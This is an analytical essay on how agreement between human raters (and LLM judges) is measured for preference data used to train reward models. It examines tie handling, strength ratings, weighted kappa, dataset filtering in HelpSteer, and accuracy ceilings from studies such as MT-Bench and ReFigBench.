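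Lenient scoring of ties can make agreement between raters look much higher. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) used two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to judge which of two AI-written job interviews looked less like the work of an AI. The judges could call a tie, and did so in 32% and 17% of comparisons. The hardest comparison was between interviews that two different models had written by the same method, with one copy of the model playing the interviewer and another the candidate. The judges gave the same answer in only 30.5% of these cases, but the figure rose to 86.5% when a tie counted as agreeing with any answer.

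De Baer and colleagues conclude that agreement is high once the judges have room to express uncertainty, but the numbers give that conclusion little support. In 56% of these comparisons, exactly one judge called a tie, and the lenient rule counted all of them as agreements. The judges picked opposite winners in another 13.5%. When both judges picked a winner, they agreed at most 69% of the time, and that assumes every original match was a shared winner rather than a shared tie. Two judges who answered at random at the overall tie rates of 32% and 17% would reach about 72% agreement under the lenient rule.

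The lenient rule is useful for measuring how rarely two judges contradict each other outright, but it can't distinguish judges who make the same judgments from judges who often answer "tie."

### Two models of when raters answer "tie"

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two older extensions that do.

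P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. In their model, a rater perceives the score gap with some random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived gap is larger than a threshold. With r₁ and r₂ as the scores of the two responses:

chance that response 1 wins = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + θe^r₂)

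The chance that response 2 wins follows by swapping the scores, and whatever probability remains goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1, and the threshold on the perceived gap is its natural logarithm. If the two scores are equal, each response wins with probability 1/(1 + θ), which leaves:

chance of a tie at equal quality = (θ − 1)/(θ + 1)

At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. For a balanced pair, the chance of a tie is one third at θ = 2, so three-way agreement is at its lowest. The chance of a tie rises to one half at θ = 3, as in the five-score example, and agreement returns to 50% at θ = 5.

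Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different principle. Davidson wanted the two responses' chances of winning to keep the ratio that Bradley–Terry gives them, e^r₁ to e^r₂, however many ties there are. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances. The three answers then have these relative weights:

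first : second : tie = e^r₁ : e^r₂ : 2ν√(e^r₁ × e^r₂)

At equal quality the chance of a tie is ν/(1 + ν), so ν = 1 gives one half.

With both models set to give ties half the time at equal quality, they differ most on clear pairs.

| Score gap | Agreement under Bradley–Terry | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Three-way agreement, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Three-way agreement, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
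| 0 | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 61% | 42% | 41% | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 91% | 11% | 77% | 30% | 54% |

The Rao–Kupper version looks more plausible at a gap of 3, where 95% of raters would choose the better response under Bradley–Terry, because it seems odd for 30% to call such a pair a tie. But that depends on why raters answer "tie", since ties on clear pairs would be common if some raters choose it to save effort.

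The models also differ in how discarding ties affects the results within a single pair. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes split between the two responses as Bradley–Terry predicts. Under Rao–Kupper, the split becomes more lopsided, because the threshold removes the raters who perceived only a small gap, and they are the ones most likely to have picked the weaker response. At a gap of 1, decisive-only agreement is 61% under Davidson and 70% under Rao–Kupper. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, decisive-only scoring inflates agreement both by giving less weight to close pairs and by keeping the raters who saw the clearest difference on each remaining pair.

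### What raters do when there is no tie button

To compare forced-choice data with data that include ties, researchers must assume how a rater who would answer "tie" chooses when she can't. Liu and colleagues assume that she picks either response with equal probability. The first response's chance of winning under forced choice is then its chance of winning when ties are allowed, plus half the chance of a tie. The forced-choice estimates in this section make the same assumption.

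Liu and colleagues use the Rao–Kupper model and find that an ordinary reward model trained on forced choices learns score gaps that are too small. With θ = 3, a true gap of 1 is learned as 0.77, and small gaps shrink by about a quarter. They propose a correction that widens the gaps again during training.

But a rater who would have answered "tie" may still lean slightly towards one response. In the Rao–Kupper model, she perceives a gap that is too small to report. If she follows that lean when forced to choose, the model reduces to plain Bradley–Terry, the learned gaps are right, and the correction would make them too large. At a true gap of 1, two raters would agree 61% of the time if they follow their leans and 57% if they toss coins. On a balanced pair, they would agree half the time either way.

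If people follow weak preferences that others share, the tie button lowers agreement on unbalanced pairs by more than the coin-toss formula predicts, and the earlier estimate of 71% for MT-Bench under forced choice is too low.

An experiment could test the coin-toss assumption by asking raters who answer "tie" to pick a winner anyway. The assumption holds if their picks split evenly, even on pairs where most other raters prefer the same response. Liu and colleagues describe such a two-step procedure, but they had no human data of this kind and used ties labeled by language models instead.

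Their printed examples are also a reason for caution about inferring ties from scores. One shows two answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. The first lists several interpretations, and the second drifts into remarks about wanting children to have a good life. The ten reward models gave both the same average score, but many readers would surely prefer one.

Much of the data used to train models with ties has the same weakness, because the ties come from scores rather than from people. Guo and colleagues treat two responses as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same quality score. They give an example of why this can be better than ignoring ties. In a widely used training set, two answers explain that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 scored both at 8.5, yet the dataset lists one as preferred and the other as rejected.

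Chen and colleagues constructed their own tied pairs. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and paired the two with the closest automatic quality scores. For the Reddit summaries, they took the pair with the smallest score gap for each post. They used these pairs in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding the close pairs as ordinary wins and losses made the trained models worse. Marking them as ties, and replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao–Kupper or Davidson, avoided this.

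Both teams had to choose how often raters would call two equally good responses a tie, and neither estimated this from how often people answer "tie". Chen and colleagues assumed half the time. Guo and colleagues' main setting implies about 24%, and they report that results changed little across settings that imply 5% to 38%.

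## What do strength ratings add, and how do they change the statistic?

A *strength rating* records which item in a pair a rater prefers and by how much. When two raters disagree, they might both answer "slightly better", which suggests the pair is close, or both answer "much better", which suggests their tastes conflict. Forced choice records only the preferred item, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

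### The scales in use

Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point scale measured raters' *confidence*, while most later scales measure how much better one response is than the other. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction and scored the answers from −3 to +3. They left out zero to discourage raters from staying neutral, though a rater could answer that neither response was valid. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for more than 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

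Developers don't always use the strength ratings they collect. Meta again collected four levels for Llama 3, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta treated the top two as equivalent in training and discarded the rest.

### Three statistics from the same answers

*Exact agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, including strength. *Direction agreement* is the share in which they pick the same winner, regardless of strength, so on a scale without a zero it equals the agreement rate A. *Weighted agreement* gives partial credit when the answers differ, and less credit the further apart they are.

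The usual weighted measure is quadratic-weighted kappa. Its penalty is the squared distance between two answers, and it compares two averages:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty for two raters of the same pair) / (average penalty for two answers drawn at random from the dataset)

Kappa is 1 if raters always give identical answers, and about 0 if their answers are no closer than random ones.

Squaring the distance between ratings gives disagreements over near ties a small penalty. The two ends of the scale, −3 and +3, are 6 points apart, so the largest penalty is 36. Two raters who answer "slightly better" in opposite directions are 2 points apart, for a penalty of 4, or 11% of the maximum. Two raters who prefer the same response, one slightly and one by a lot, are also 2 points apart and receive the same penalty.

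Some software penalizes opposite answers even less because it uses the order of the categories instead of their numbers. Without a zero, −1 and +1 are neighbors, so the penalty is 1 out of 25, or 4%. Two raters who prefer the same response, one "slightly" and the other "much", then receive four times the penalty of two who slightly prefer opposite responses. The scikit-learn software library, which Wang and colleagues cite for this statistic, uses the order. The calculations below use the categories' numbers.

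Two hypothetical datasets each have 100 pairs. Raters pick a winner at random on 50 of them and all pick the same winner on the other 50. In the "mild splits" dataset, raters call their pick "slightly better" on the random pairs, and either "better" or "much better", with equal chance, on the agreed pairs. In the "strong splits" dataset, these strengths are swapped. In both datasets, each response wins half the time overall.

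| Statistic | Mild splits | Strong splits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50% | 62.5% |
| Direction agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.13 |

With mild splits, raters are 2 points apart half the time on the random pairs, for an average penalty of 2. On the agreed pairs they are 1 point apart half the time, for an average penalty of 0.5. The average penalty over all pairs is 1.25. Two answers drawn at random have an average penalty of 7.5, so kappa is 1 − 1.25/7.5, or 0.83. With strong splits, the average penalty over all pairs is 6.5.

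Weighted kappa therefore differs between two datasets that have the same direction agreement. Wang and colleagues take values above 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability, but the 0.83 here can mislead, because raters choose opposite winners on a quarter of the pairs. In a more extreme dataset, 80% of the pairs could be exact ties, all rated "slightly better" one way or the other, with unanimous "much better" ratings for the rest. Direction agreement would be 60% and weighted kappa 0.69.

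Kappa also depends on how strong raters say their shared preferences are. Suppose the 50 random pairs are still rated "slightly better" and all raters use the same strength on the 50 agreed pairs. Kappa is then 0.90 if that strength is "much better", 0.80 if it is "better" and 0.50 if it is "slightly better". Direction agreement is 75% in all three cases because the winners don't change.

Raters differ in how often they give extreme scores. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, experts scored paintings one at a time from 1 to 5, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. In HelpSteer3, the overall ratings from one labeling company cluster near −2 and +2, while those from the company that handled the multilingual data cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts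 were easier and the responses closer. The multilingual data also have the lowest kappa, 0.857 compared with about 0.895 for the other parts, and hedged ratings alone could account for some of that difference.

### When strong preferences conflict

Strength ratings don't always raise measured agreement by much. Dsouza and Kovatchev coded their students' answers from −2 to +2, with zero for no preference. Weighted kappa was 0.40 for direction alone and 0.43 with strength included.

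The reason is that many of the conflicts were strong. The two students picked opposite winners on 19% of pairs. On 13% of pairs, their ratings were three or four points apart, which is possible only if they picked opposite winners and at least one of them answered "much better". So about two thirds of the conflicts involved at least one strong preference. In the rest, about 6% of all pairs, each student rated a different answer "a little better". Unless students used "much better" loosely, most of the conflicts were not over pairs that both students found close.

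### How HelpSteer3 was filtered

HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 covers only the ratings left after filtering. Each pair had three to five raters. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. They also removed any pair that a rater marked as having no valid response.

Keeping only the three most similar ratings can create agreement where there was none. Suppose raters see no difference and answer −1 or +1 at random. Three raters are unanimous 25% of the time. With four raters, the three most similar ratings are unanimous 62.5% of the time. With five, at least three ratings must match, so the three that are kept are always unanimous.

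Because the filter keeps only pairs whose three ratings span at most 2 points, the average penalty within a pair is at most 2.7. Two ratings drawn at random have an average penalty of about 7.6, given the standard deviation of 1.95 reported for HelpSteer3. Kappa therefore can't fall much below 0.65, even if every remaining pair has the most disagreement the filter allows.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of filter in HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings and 0.843 after filtering, or 0.878 once they had also removed pairs with an average rating near zero. The raw figure better reflects how much people agreed. For unfiltered MultiPref ratings, *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of only 0.268.

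### The held-out-rater audit

Khorasani and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to test whether strong ratings predict another rater's choice. They withheld one rater's answer for a pair. If the other raters had all picked the same winner, the researchers averaged their strength ratings and checked whether the withheld answer picked that winner too. They repeated this for each rater of each pair, which gave 7,165 usable votes on 2,467 pairs.

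| Average strength of the other ratings | Withheld votes | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates apply only where the other raters agreed. That condition favors clear pairs. When three raters split two against one, withholding the dissenter's vote leaves two that agree, and the audit counts one miss. Withholding either of the other votes leaves a split, and the audit discards the case. A split pair therefore contributes one vote, while a unanimous pair contributes three.

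For any dataset with three raters per pair, the audit's overall rate is U/A, where U is the share of pairs with a unanimous vote and A is the rate at which two raters agree. If A is 73%, U is 59.5%, and when two raters agree, the withheld third rater matches them about 82% of the time. Counting only pairs on which the other two raters agree raises the figure by nine points by itself.

In HelpSteer3, the 118 misses correspond to 118 split pairs out of 2,467. Two raters drawn from the released ratings therefore pick the same winner 96.8% of the time. This rate is calculated after the filtering, so it isn't how often the original raters agreed either.

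The filter also guarantees the two 100% rates. If two raters prefer the same response with an average strength above 1.5, at least one of them answered "better" or "much better". Any answer in the other direction would be at least 3 points from that rating, so the filter would have dropped the pair. The only splits that can survive are between opposite "slightly better" answers, so all 118 misses must come from cases where both of the other raters answered "slightly better". The low group's average strength of 1.229 implies about 1,750 such cases, and the withheld rater dissented in about 7% of them.

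Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger ratings predict more reproducible choices. That may well be true, but the audit couldn't have shown the opposite, because the filter had already removed every conflict involving a strong rating. A fair test would need the unfiltered ratings.

The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* doesn't have this problem. People were 15 points more likely to repeat a "much better" choice than a "slightly better" one, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the evidence is weak.

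### What "slightly better" can mean

Suppose two summaries are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Every rater may pick the one without the mistake and call it slightly better. The difference is tiny, but p is close to 1 and raters nearly always agree. Now suppose one summary is more accurate and the other more complete. A rater who can't decide which matters more may also answer "slightly better", but because she is unsure, and another rater could easily prefer the other summary.

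A "slightly better" rating is therefore not the same as a near tie. The lowest level in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", uses one label for both a negligible difference and an unsure rater. Asking raters separately how large the difference is and how sure they are would distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that raters can see small differences consistently, but their result could be due to chance. Their raters scored each response separately for helpfulness before comparing the two. When the two scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. However, "consistent" describes only the three most similar ratings for each pair. Raters answering at random between −1 and +1 would produce a consistent trio in 25% of cases if a pair had three raters, and in 100% if it had five.

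Liu, Pan and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity by defining "slightly better" in the instructions to mean that 75% of people would prefer that response. Two raters forced to choose between such a pair would agree 62.5% of the time.

The new definition would also require raters to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Suppose every rater correctly guesses that 75% of people prefer the first response. All of them should then answer that the first is slightly better, including the quarter who prefer the second. Direction agreement would rise from 62.5% to 100% with the same people and the same pair.

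### Calibrating one person's scale

If one rater's "much better" is another's "slightly better", a developer can't treat their ratings alike. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each rater. They compared the rater's labels with their own and chose the threshold above which they expected the two to match 80% of the time on average. That threshold might be moderate for a cautious rater but near the top of the scale for an overconfident one.

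The team used the thresholds to select reward models, testing them only on the higher-confidence labels. When the team also left low-confidence labels out of the training data, reward models became less accurate, so those labels evidently weren't pure noise, though they were less useful than the others.

Such a threshold gives different people's ratings a common meaning, but it doesn't remove all the near ties. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6 among the researchers, a randomly chosen researcher matches any given label at most 60% of the time. If half the labels above the threshold were on such near ties and the researchers always matched the other half, the labels could still match 80% of the time overall. The threshold also makes the researchers' preferences the standard, so a rater with firm but different tastes would look overconfident, however consistent her answers were.

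### Reward-model accuracy by strength

With strength ratings, researchers can also see where a reward model fails. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and *Llama 2* reports how accurately each predicted raters' choices at each strength.

| Rater's answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
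| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All answers | 63.2% | 64.5% |

At the lowest level, both models do only slightly better than chance, as we would expect if many of those pairs were near ties. According to the report, raters also agreed with each other more often when the responses were more distinct.

However, low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the pairs were close, because a poor model can also cause it. On the same helpfulness pairs, where the rater had answered "significantly better", the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model only 64.6%.

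The mix of strengths in a test set also strongly affects the reported accuracy. Meta's helpfulness model is 63% accurate on all the helpfulness data but 81% accurate on the strongest preferences alone. The more recent *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* evaluates its reward model only on pairs where the user answered "much better", because the "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent in the repeat test. Its accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with a figure for all pairs.

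Meta also used the ratings in training by requiring a larger score gap when the rater had reported a larger difference. This improved the helpfulness model, mainly on the clearer pairs.

Later results suggest that one rater's stated strength adds little. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref with a method that ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. When they ranked by stated strength, they ranked each rater's answers separately because people use the labels differently. Accuracy on a separate benchmark was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, a difference that could easily be chance. When they ranked by how much the four raters of each pair agreed, accuracy was 3.0 points higher. They attribute the weak result for stated strength to noise in people's reports and to an imbalance between "slight" and "clear"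 answers that limited how many comparisons the method could rank.

Strength ratings seem to have helped more in HelpSteer2-Preference. Giving stronger preferences more weight in training raised a reward model's benchmark score from 91.5 to 92.7, while Meta's method of requiring a larger gap left it at 91.5. Each strength rating in that dataset averages three raters' judgments, which may have removed some of the noise that Kaufmann and colleagues found in individual ratings.

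## Can a model agree with people more than they agree with each other?

A model can match people's choices more often than people match each other's, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. When two raters judge a close pair, chance affects both answers. If a model that always picks the more popular response replaces one of the raters, chance affects only the remaining rater's answer.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first of two summaries. Two raters drawn at random agree 62.5% of the time, but a model that picks the first summary agrees with a random rater 75% of the time. More generally, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first summary, and let d be the distance between p and 1/2. A model that picks the majority's choice agrees with a random rater with probability 1/2 + d, while two random raters agree with probability 1/2 + 2d². Because d is at most 1/2, 2d² is never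 larger than d, so the model agrees with a rater at least as often as a second rater would. The two rates are equal only when raters split evenly or are unanimous, and the gap is largest, at 12.5 points, when they split 75–25.

### The accuracy ceiling

No fixed set of predictions can match individual raters more often than naming the favorite on every pair. The average of that best rate over a dataset is the *accuracy ceiling*, M:

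M = 1/2 + (mean of d)

The agreement rate A is still 1/2 + 2 × (mean of d²). M is at least A, because naming the favorite does at least as well as a second rater on every pair. It also has an upper limit, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of d is therefore at most √((A − 1/2)/2), which gives:

A ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, the ceiling on a model's agreement with them is between 73% and 84%. The ceiling is 73% for the coin-flip dataset, because a model can match every rater on the unanimous pairs but only half of them on the ties. It is 84% for the 84–16 dataset, and in between if quality gaps follow a normal curve.

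| Rater agreement | Lowest ceiling | Ceiling with normal gaps | Highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the same inequality in 1967 for a different problem. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item it has seen. With unlimited examples, the copied label behaves like a second rater's answer, so the classifier errs as often as two raters disagree. Cover and Hart showed that this error is at most twice the lowest error any classifier could achieve. If raters disagree 27% of the time, even the best model must get at least 13.5% of their answers wrong, and the full inequality raises that minimum to 16%.

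A model's score can also narrow down how many pairs could be near ties. Suppose raters agree 73% of the time and a model matches them 80% of the time. The average margin must then be at least 0.30, which rules out the coin-flip dataset. At most 38% of pairs can be near ties, compared with 56% if we know only the agreement rate.

### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on 85% of decisive votes on MT-Bench's first turn, while people matched each other on 81%. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4 has better judgment than people, because a model could reach 85% just by being good at guessing which answer most people prefer. If people agree with each other 81% of the time, a model that always picked the majority's answer could match individual votes up to 89% of the time, or about 86% if quality gaps follow a normal curve.

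The paper's appendix explains this with a small example. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees. GPT-4 agrees with two of the people if it votes A, and with one if it votes B. In this example, siding with the majority is therefore enough for GPT-4 to agree with people twice as often as they agree with each other.

The 85% and the 81% also cover different votes. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Dropping ties left 859 of the 1,343 votes, so the 85% excludes the pairs on which GPT-4's verdict depended on the order.

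Leaving out a judge's ties and inconsistent verdicts can greatly raise its measured agreement with people. An early version of Claude matched people on 85% of decisive votes, as GPT-4 did, but only 648 of 1,341 votes remained after the team dropped Claude's ties and inconsistent verdicts. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, Claude matched people 54% of the time, 12 points below GPT-4's 66%, while people matched each other 63% of the time.

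### Testing a ceiling on its own votes

Zheng and colleagues also measured an upper bound directly, by checking how often the majority of the human votes matched an individual human vote. Without ties, they matched 90% of the time on the first turn and 91% on the second. Both figures slightly exceed the highest ceilings that people's agreement allows, 89% and 90%.

The measured bound is too high because each vote helps to decide the majority against which it is then checked. With two votes on a pair, the majority matches both if they agree, and the team's rule gives it half credit if they don't. With three votes, it matches all of them if they are unanimous and two of them otherwise. In both cases, the average works out at:

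agreement of the majority with its own votes = (1 + A) / 2

For agreement of 81% and 82%, this formula gives 90.5% and 91%, almost exactly what the team found. The formula depends only on A, so the measurement adds no information about the ceiling. An exact tie shows how large the error can be. If three raters choose at random, the majority matches their votes 75% of the time on average, but matches a fourth rater's vote only 50% of the time.

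Inoshita measured the same kind of error in a simulation with a known ceiling of 73.9%. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 texts with seven possible labels. Treating the observed shares of labels as the true probabilities overestimated the ceiling by 7.2 points with three annotators per text and by 4.4 points with five. A corrected estimate was off by no more than 0.3 points on average, but Inoshita drew the data from the same family of distributions that the correction assumes, which made an accurate estimate easier to get.

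Inoshita's remedy is to split each text's annotators into two groups, estimate the ceiling from one group and test the classifier on the other. If the classifier still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, Inoshita treats this as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the two numbers may measure different things. This happened on the emotion data, where the estimated ceiling for seven emotion categories ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the method, and the classifier's accuracy of 61.2% was just above the lowest estimate.

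Splitting removes the circularity, but it leaves fewer votes for finding the favorite. If a developer takes the majority of one group as the prediction, the measured ceiling is too low, because a small group often picks the less popular response. Inoshita uses such a predictor only to check a ceiling calculated another way. The table shows the size of both errors when raters agree 73% of the time.

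| Ceiling, A = 73% | Every pair 84–16 | Beta curve | Coin flips and unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, tested on the same votes | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| True ceiling (M) | 83.9% | 80.2% | 73% |
| Majority of three, tested on a fourth vote | 79.2% | 76.2% | 73% |
| Majority of two, tested on a third vote | 73% | 73% | 73% |

With three votes per pair, neither method gives any information beyond the agreement rate. When two raters split, their "majority" has to be picked at random, so the majority of two predicts a third vote no better than a single rater does. A fourth vote helps here for the same reason it helps in counting near ties.

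### Correcting a score for noisy raters

Some researchers try to remove the raters' noise from a model's score. In *TripScore*, Qu and colleagues built an automatic evaluator that scores travel itineraries using fixed rules and a language model's ratings. It picked the travel specialists' preferred itinerary in 60.3% of pairs. The specialists agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, and from this the team calculated that each specialist gives the true answer 83.9% of the time.

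Let e be the chance that the evaluator gives the true answer. It matches a specialist when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer, and there were two possible wrong answers on each pair:

match rate = 0.839e + 0.161(1 − e)/2

Setting the match rate to 60.3% gives an e of 68.9%. The team reports this as 82% of the human ceiling.

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally noisy, which makes 83.9% the highest ceiling consistent with how often the specialists agreed. If they disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, the ceiling would be 71.7%. Equal noise seems unlikely here. The itineraries came from three different models, and specialists saw only pairs in which both itineraries had passed basic checks, such as whether attractions were open at the planned time. Probably some of those pairs were nearly tied and others had a clear winner.

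When noise is concentrated in near ties, the correction can give two very different evaluators the same score. In the earlier extreme case of 73% agreement under forced choice, raters split 60–40 on 56% of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. One evaluator gets every unanimous pair right but picks the less popular response on every near tie. Another picks the more popular response on every near tie but gets a quarter of the unanimous pairs wrong.

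Both evaluators match individual raters about 66% of the time, and the two-answer version of the correction raises both scores to about 74%. That is far from how often either one picks the raters' favorite, which is 44% of pairs for the first evaluator and 89% for the second. Although their scores are about the same, most people would trust the first evaluator more, because it goes wrong only on pairs where raters are nearly split.

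A simpler problem with the 68.9% is that the formula describes agreement with a single specialist, but Qu and colleagues scored the evaluator against the majority of three, which is much less noisy. Correcting for this gives about 61 or 62%, even if every pair is equally noisy. The sample is also small for such a fine adjustment, with a 95% interval of 53% to 67% for the evaluator's raw accuracy.

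### Comparing people and models with a hidden answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) asks whether researchers can show that a model is more accurate than people when nobody knows the right answers. It compares an upper limit on people's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

How often people agree limits how accurate they can be. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, people's average accuracy is at most √A, which is 85% when agreement is 73%. The earlier formula gives a slightly tighter limit of 84% because it also accounts for cases where two people agree on a wrong answer. That formula applies here because a hidden answer key is a fixed set of answers, and raters can't match it more often than M.

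Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the combined human label, usually a majority vote, as a lower limit on its true accuracy. They show that this limit holds if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. A model counts as superhuman if its lower limit exceeds the upper limit on people's accuracy.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best model they considered matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. Their limit for the average annotator was 87.9%, or 90.4% by a stricter calculation. They were 99.99% confident that this model beat the average annotator.

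The condition on shared mistakes is much harder to defend for preferences. Xu and colleagues checked it on tasks such as finding the most common color in an image, where a model can learn the right answer without copying people. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it may also learn their mistakes. If raters wrongly favor a longer answer and the model has learned the same bias, they will agree on the wrong choice.

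It is also unclear what a hidden right answer would be for two poems about a goldfish. If it means the response that most people prefer, the test is too easy, because a model would count as superhuman just for knowing which response is more popular. In the 84–16 dataset, a model that always picks the favorite would match the majority of a very large group every time, while the limit for individual raters is 85%.

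GPT-4 would not have passed even this test on MT-Bench. People agreed with each other 81% of the time, which puts the limit for individuals at 90%. GPT-4 matched the majority of human votes 85% of the time.

### A score above the ceiling

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, reported a model that appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other. They asked AI agents to rebuild figures from scientific papers as editable slides. GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and people compared two slides at a time, choosing either one or a tie. In the 2,990 votes that weren't ties, people chose the slide with the higher GPT-5.4 score 72.4% of the time. More than one person judged 154 of the pairs, and on those pairs people agreed with each other 59.1% of the time.

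If people agree with each other 59.1% of the time, a model can agree with them at most 71.3% of the time. A rate of 72.4% would be impossible if it and the 59.1% figure described the same pairs and treated ties the same way.

Chance could explain an excess this small. People agreed with each other on 91 of the 154 pairs (59.1%), and the standard error on that rate is about 4 points. Two more matches would have raised the limit above 72.4%.

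However, the judge's results suggest that the 59.1% is too low by more than that. Fan and colleagues report that the judge matched people 87% of the time when the score gap was 10 points or more. On average, at least 87% of raters must have favored the same slide in those pairs, so two such raters would agree at least 77% of the time. The same calculation works for the other score gaps.

| Gap between GPT-5.4's scores | Decisive votes | Judge matches a person | Lowest possible agreement between two people |
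|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 50% |
| 2 to 5 points | 610 | 58.2% | 51% |
| 5 to 10 points | 816 | 70.2% | 58% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 77% |

Averaged over all the votes, people must agree with each other at least 64% of the time. When Fan and colleagues averaged three runs of the judge, which removed some of its randomness, it matched people 75.1% of the time. That raises the minimum agreement between people to about 67%, almost two standard errors above the reported 59.1%.

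Ties could explain the gap. They made up 30% of human votes, and Fan and colleagues don't specify whether the 59.1% excludes them. If ties were counted as a third answer, and people matched each other's ties about half the time, as on MT-Bench, then agreement between people would be about 80% when neither chose a tie, and the ceiling could be as high as 89%. The 59.1% should then be compared with the judge's three-way agreement with people, which was between 51% and 53%, depending on how small a score difference counted as a tie. In that case, the judge would have agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

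The 154 overlapping pairs may also have been harder than the rest. The judge matched people 65.1% of the time when the same model had made both slides in the same software environment by two different methods, and 75.3% of the time otherwise. If the overlapping pairs included unusually many of these close pairs, people would have agreed less on them than on the full set.

Fan and colleagues also compare the 59% with the judge's 91% agreement on pairs where its average scores differed by more than ten points. But those are the clearest pairs, and by the same calculation two people would agree on them at least 83% of the time.

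## Does higher agreement mean better preference data?

Without finding better raters, a developer can raise the agreement rate by giving the same raters less closely matched pairs or by deleting close pairs after voting. Experiments conflict on whether this improves the data for training reward models, partly because they define a close pair differently.

### The same raters on easier pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. Raters agree 51% of the time on 400 near ties and 85% on the other 600, so the overall rate is 71.4%. If the developer deletes 200 of the near ties, the rate rises to 76.5%, and deleting the rest raises it to 85%. The labels on the remaining pairs haven't changed, so they are only as accurate as before.

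Choosing the pairs before anyone votes can have a larger effect. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) describe how UltraFeedback, a common training set, uses an automatic system to score several responses to each prompt, then pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Suppose raters agree 73% of the time on random pairs of responses, and response quality follows a normal curve. If a developer took four responses to each prompt and paired the true best with the true worst, the same raters would agree about 90% of the time. A real scoring system makes mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

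### The HelpSteer2-Preference filter

Wang and colleagues applied the same spread filter to HelpSteer2-Preference as to HelpSteer3. In HelpSteer2-Preference, it removed the 10% of pairs whose three most similar ratings spanned more than two points. A zero filter then removed the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

Together, the filters guarantee that all the ratings kept for a pair favor the same response. The only opposite ratings that can pass the spread filter are −1 and +1. Three ratings that mix these values average −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to zero, so the zero filter removes the pair. Direction agreement among the remaining ratings is therefore 100%, regardless of how good the raters were. Before the zero filter, it was about 85%, because 22% of pairs had a two-to-one split.

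The final weighted kappa of 0.878 therefore reflects only how closely the remaining ratings match in strength.

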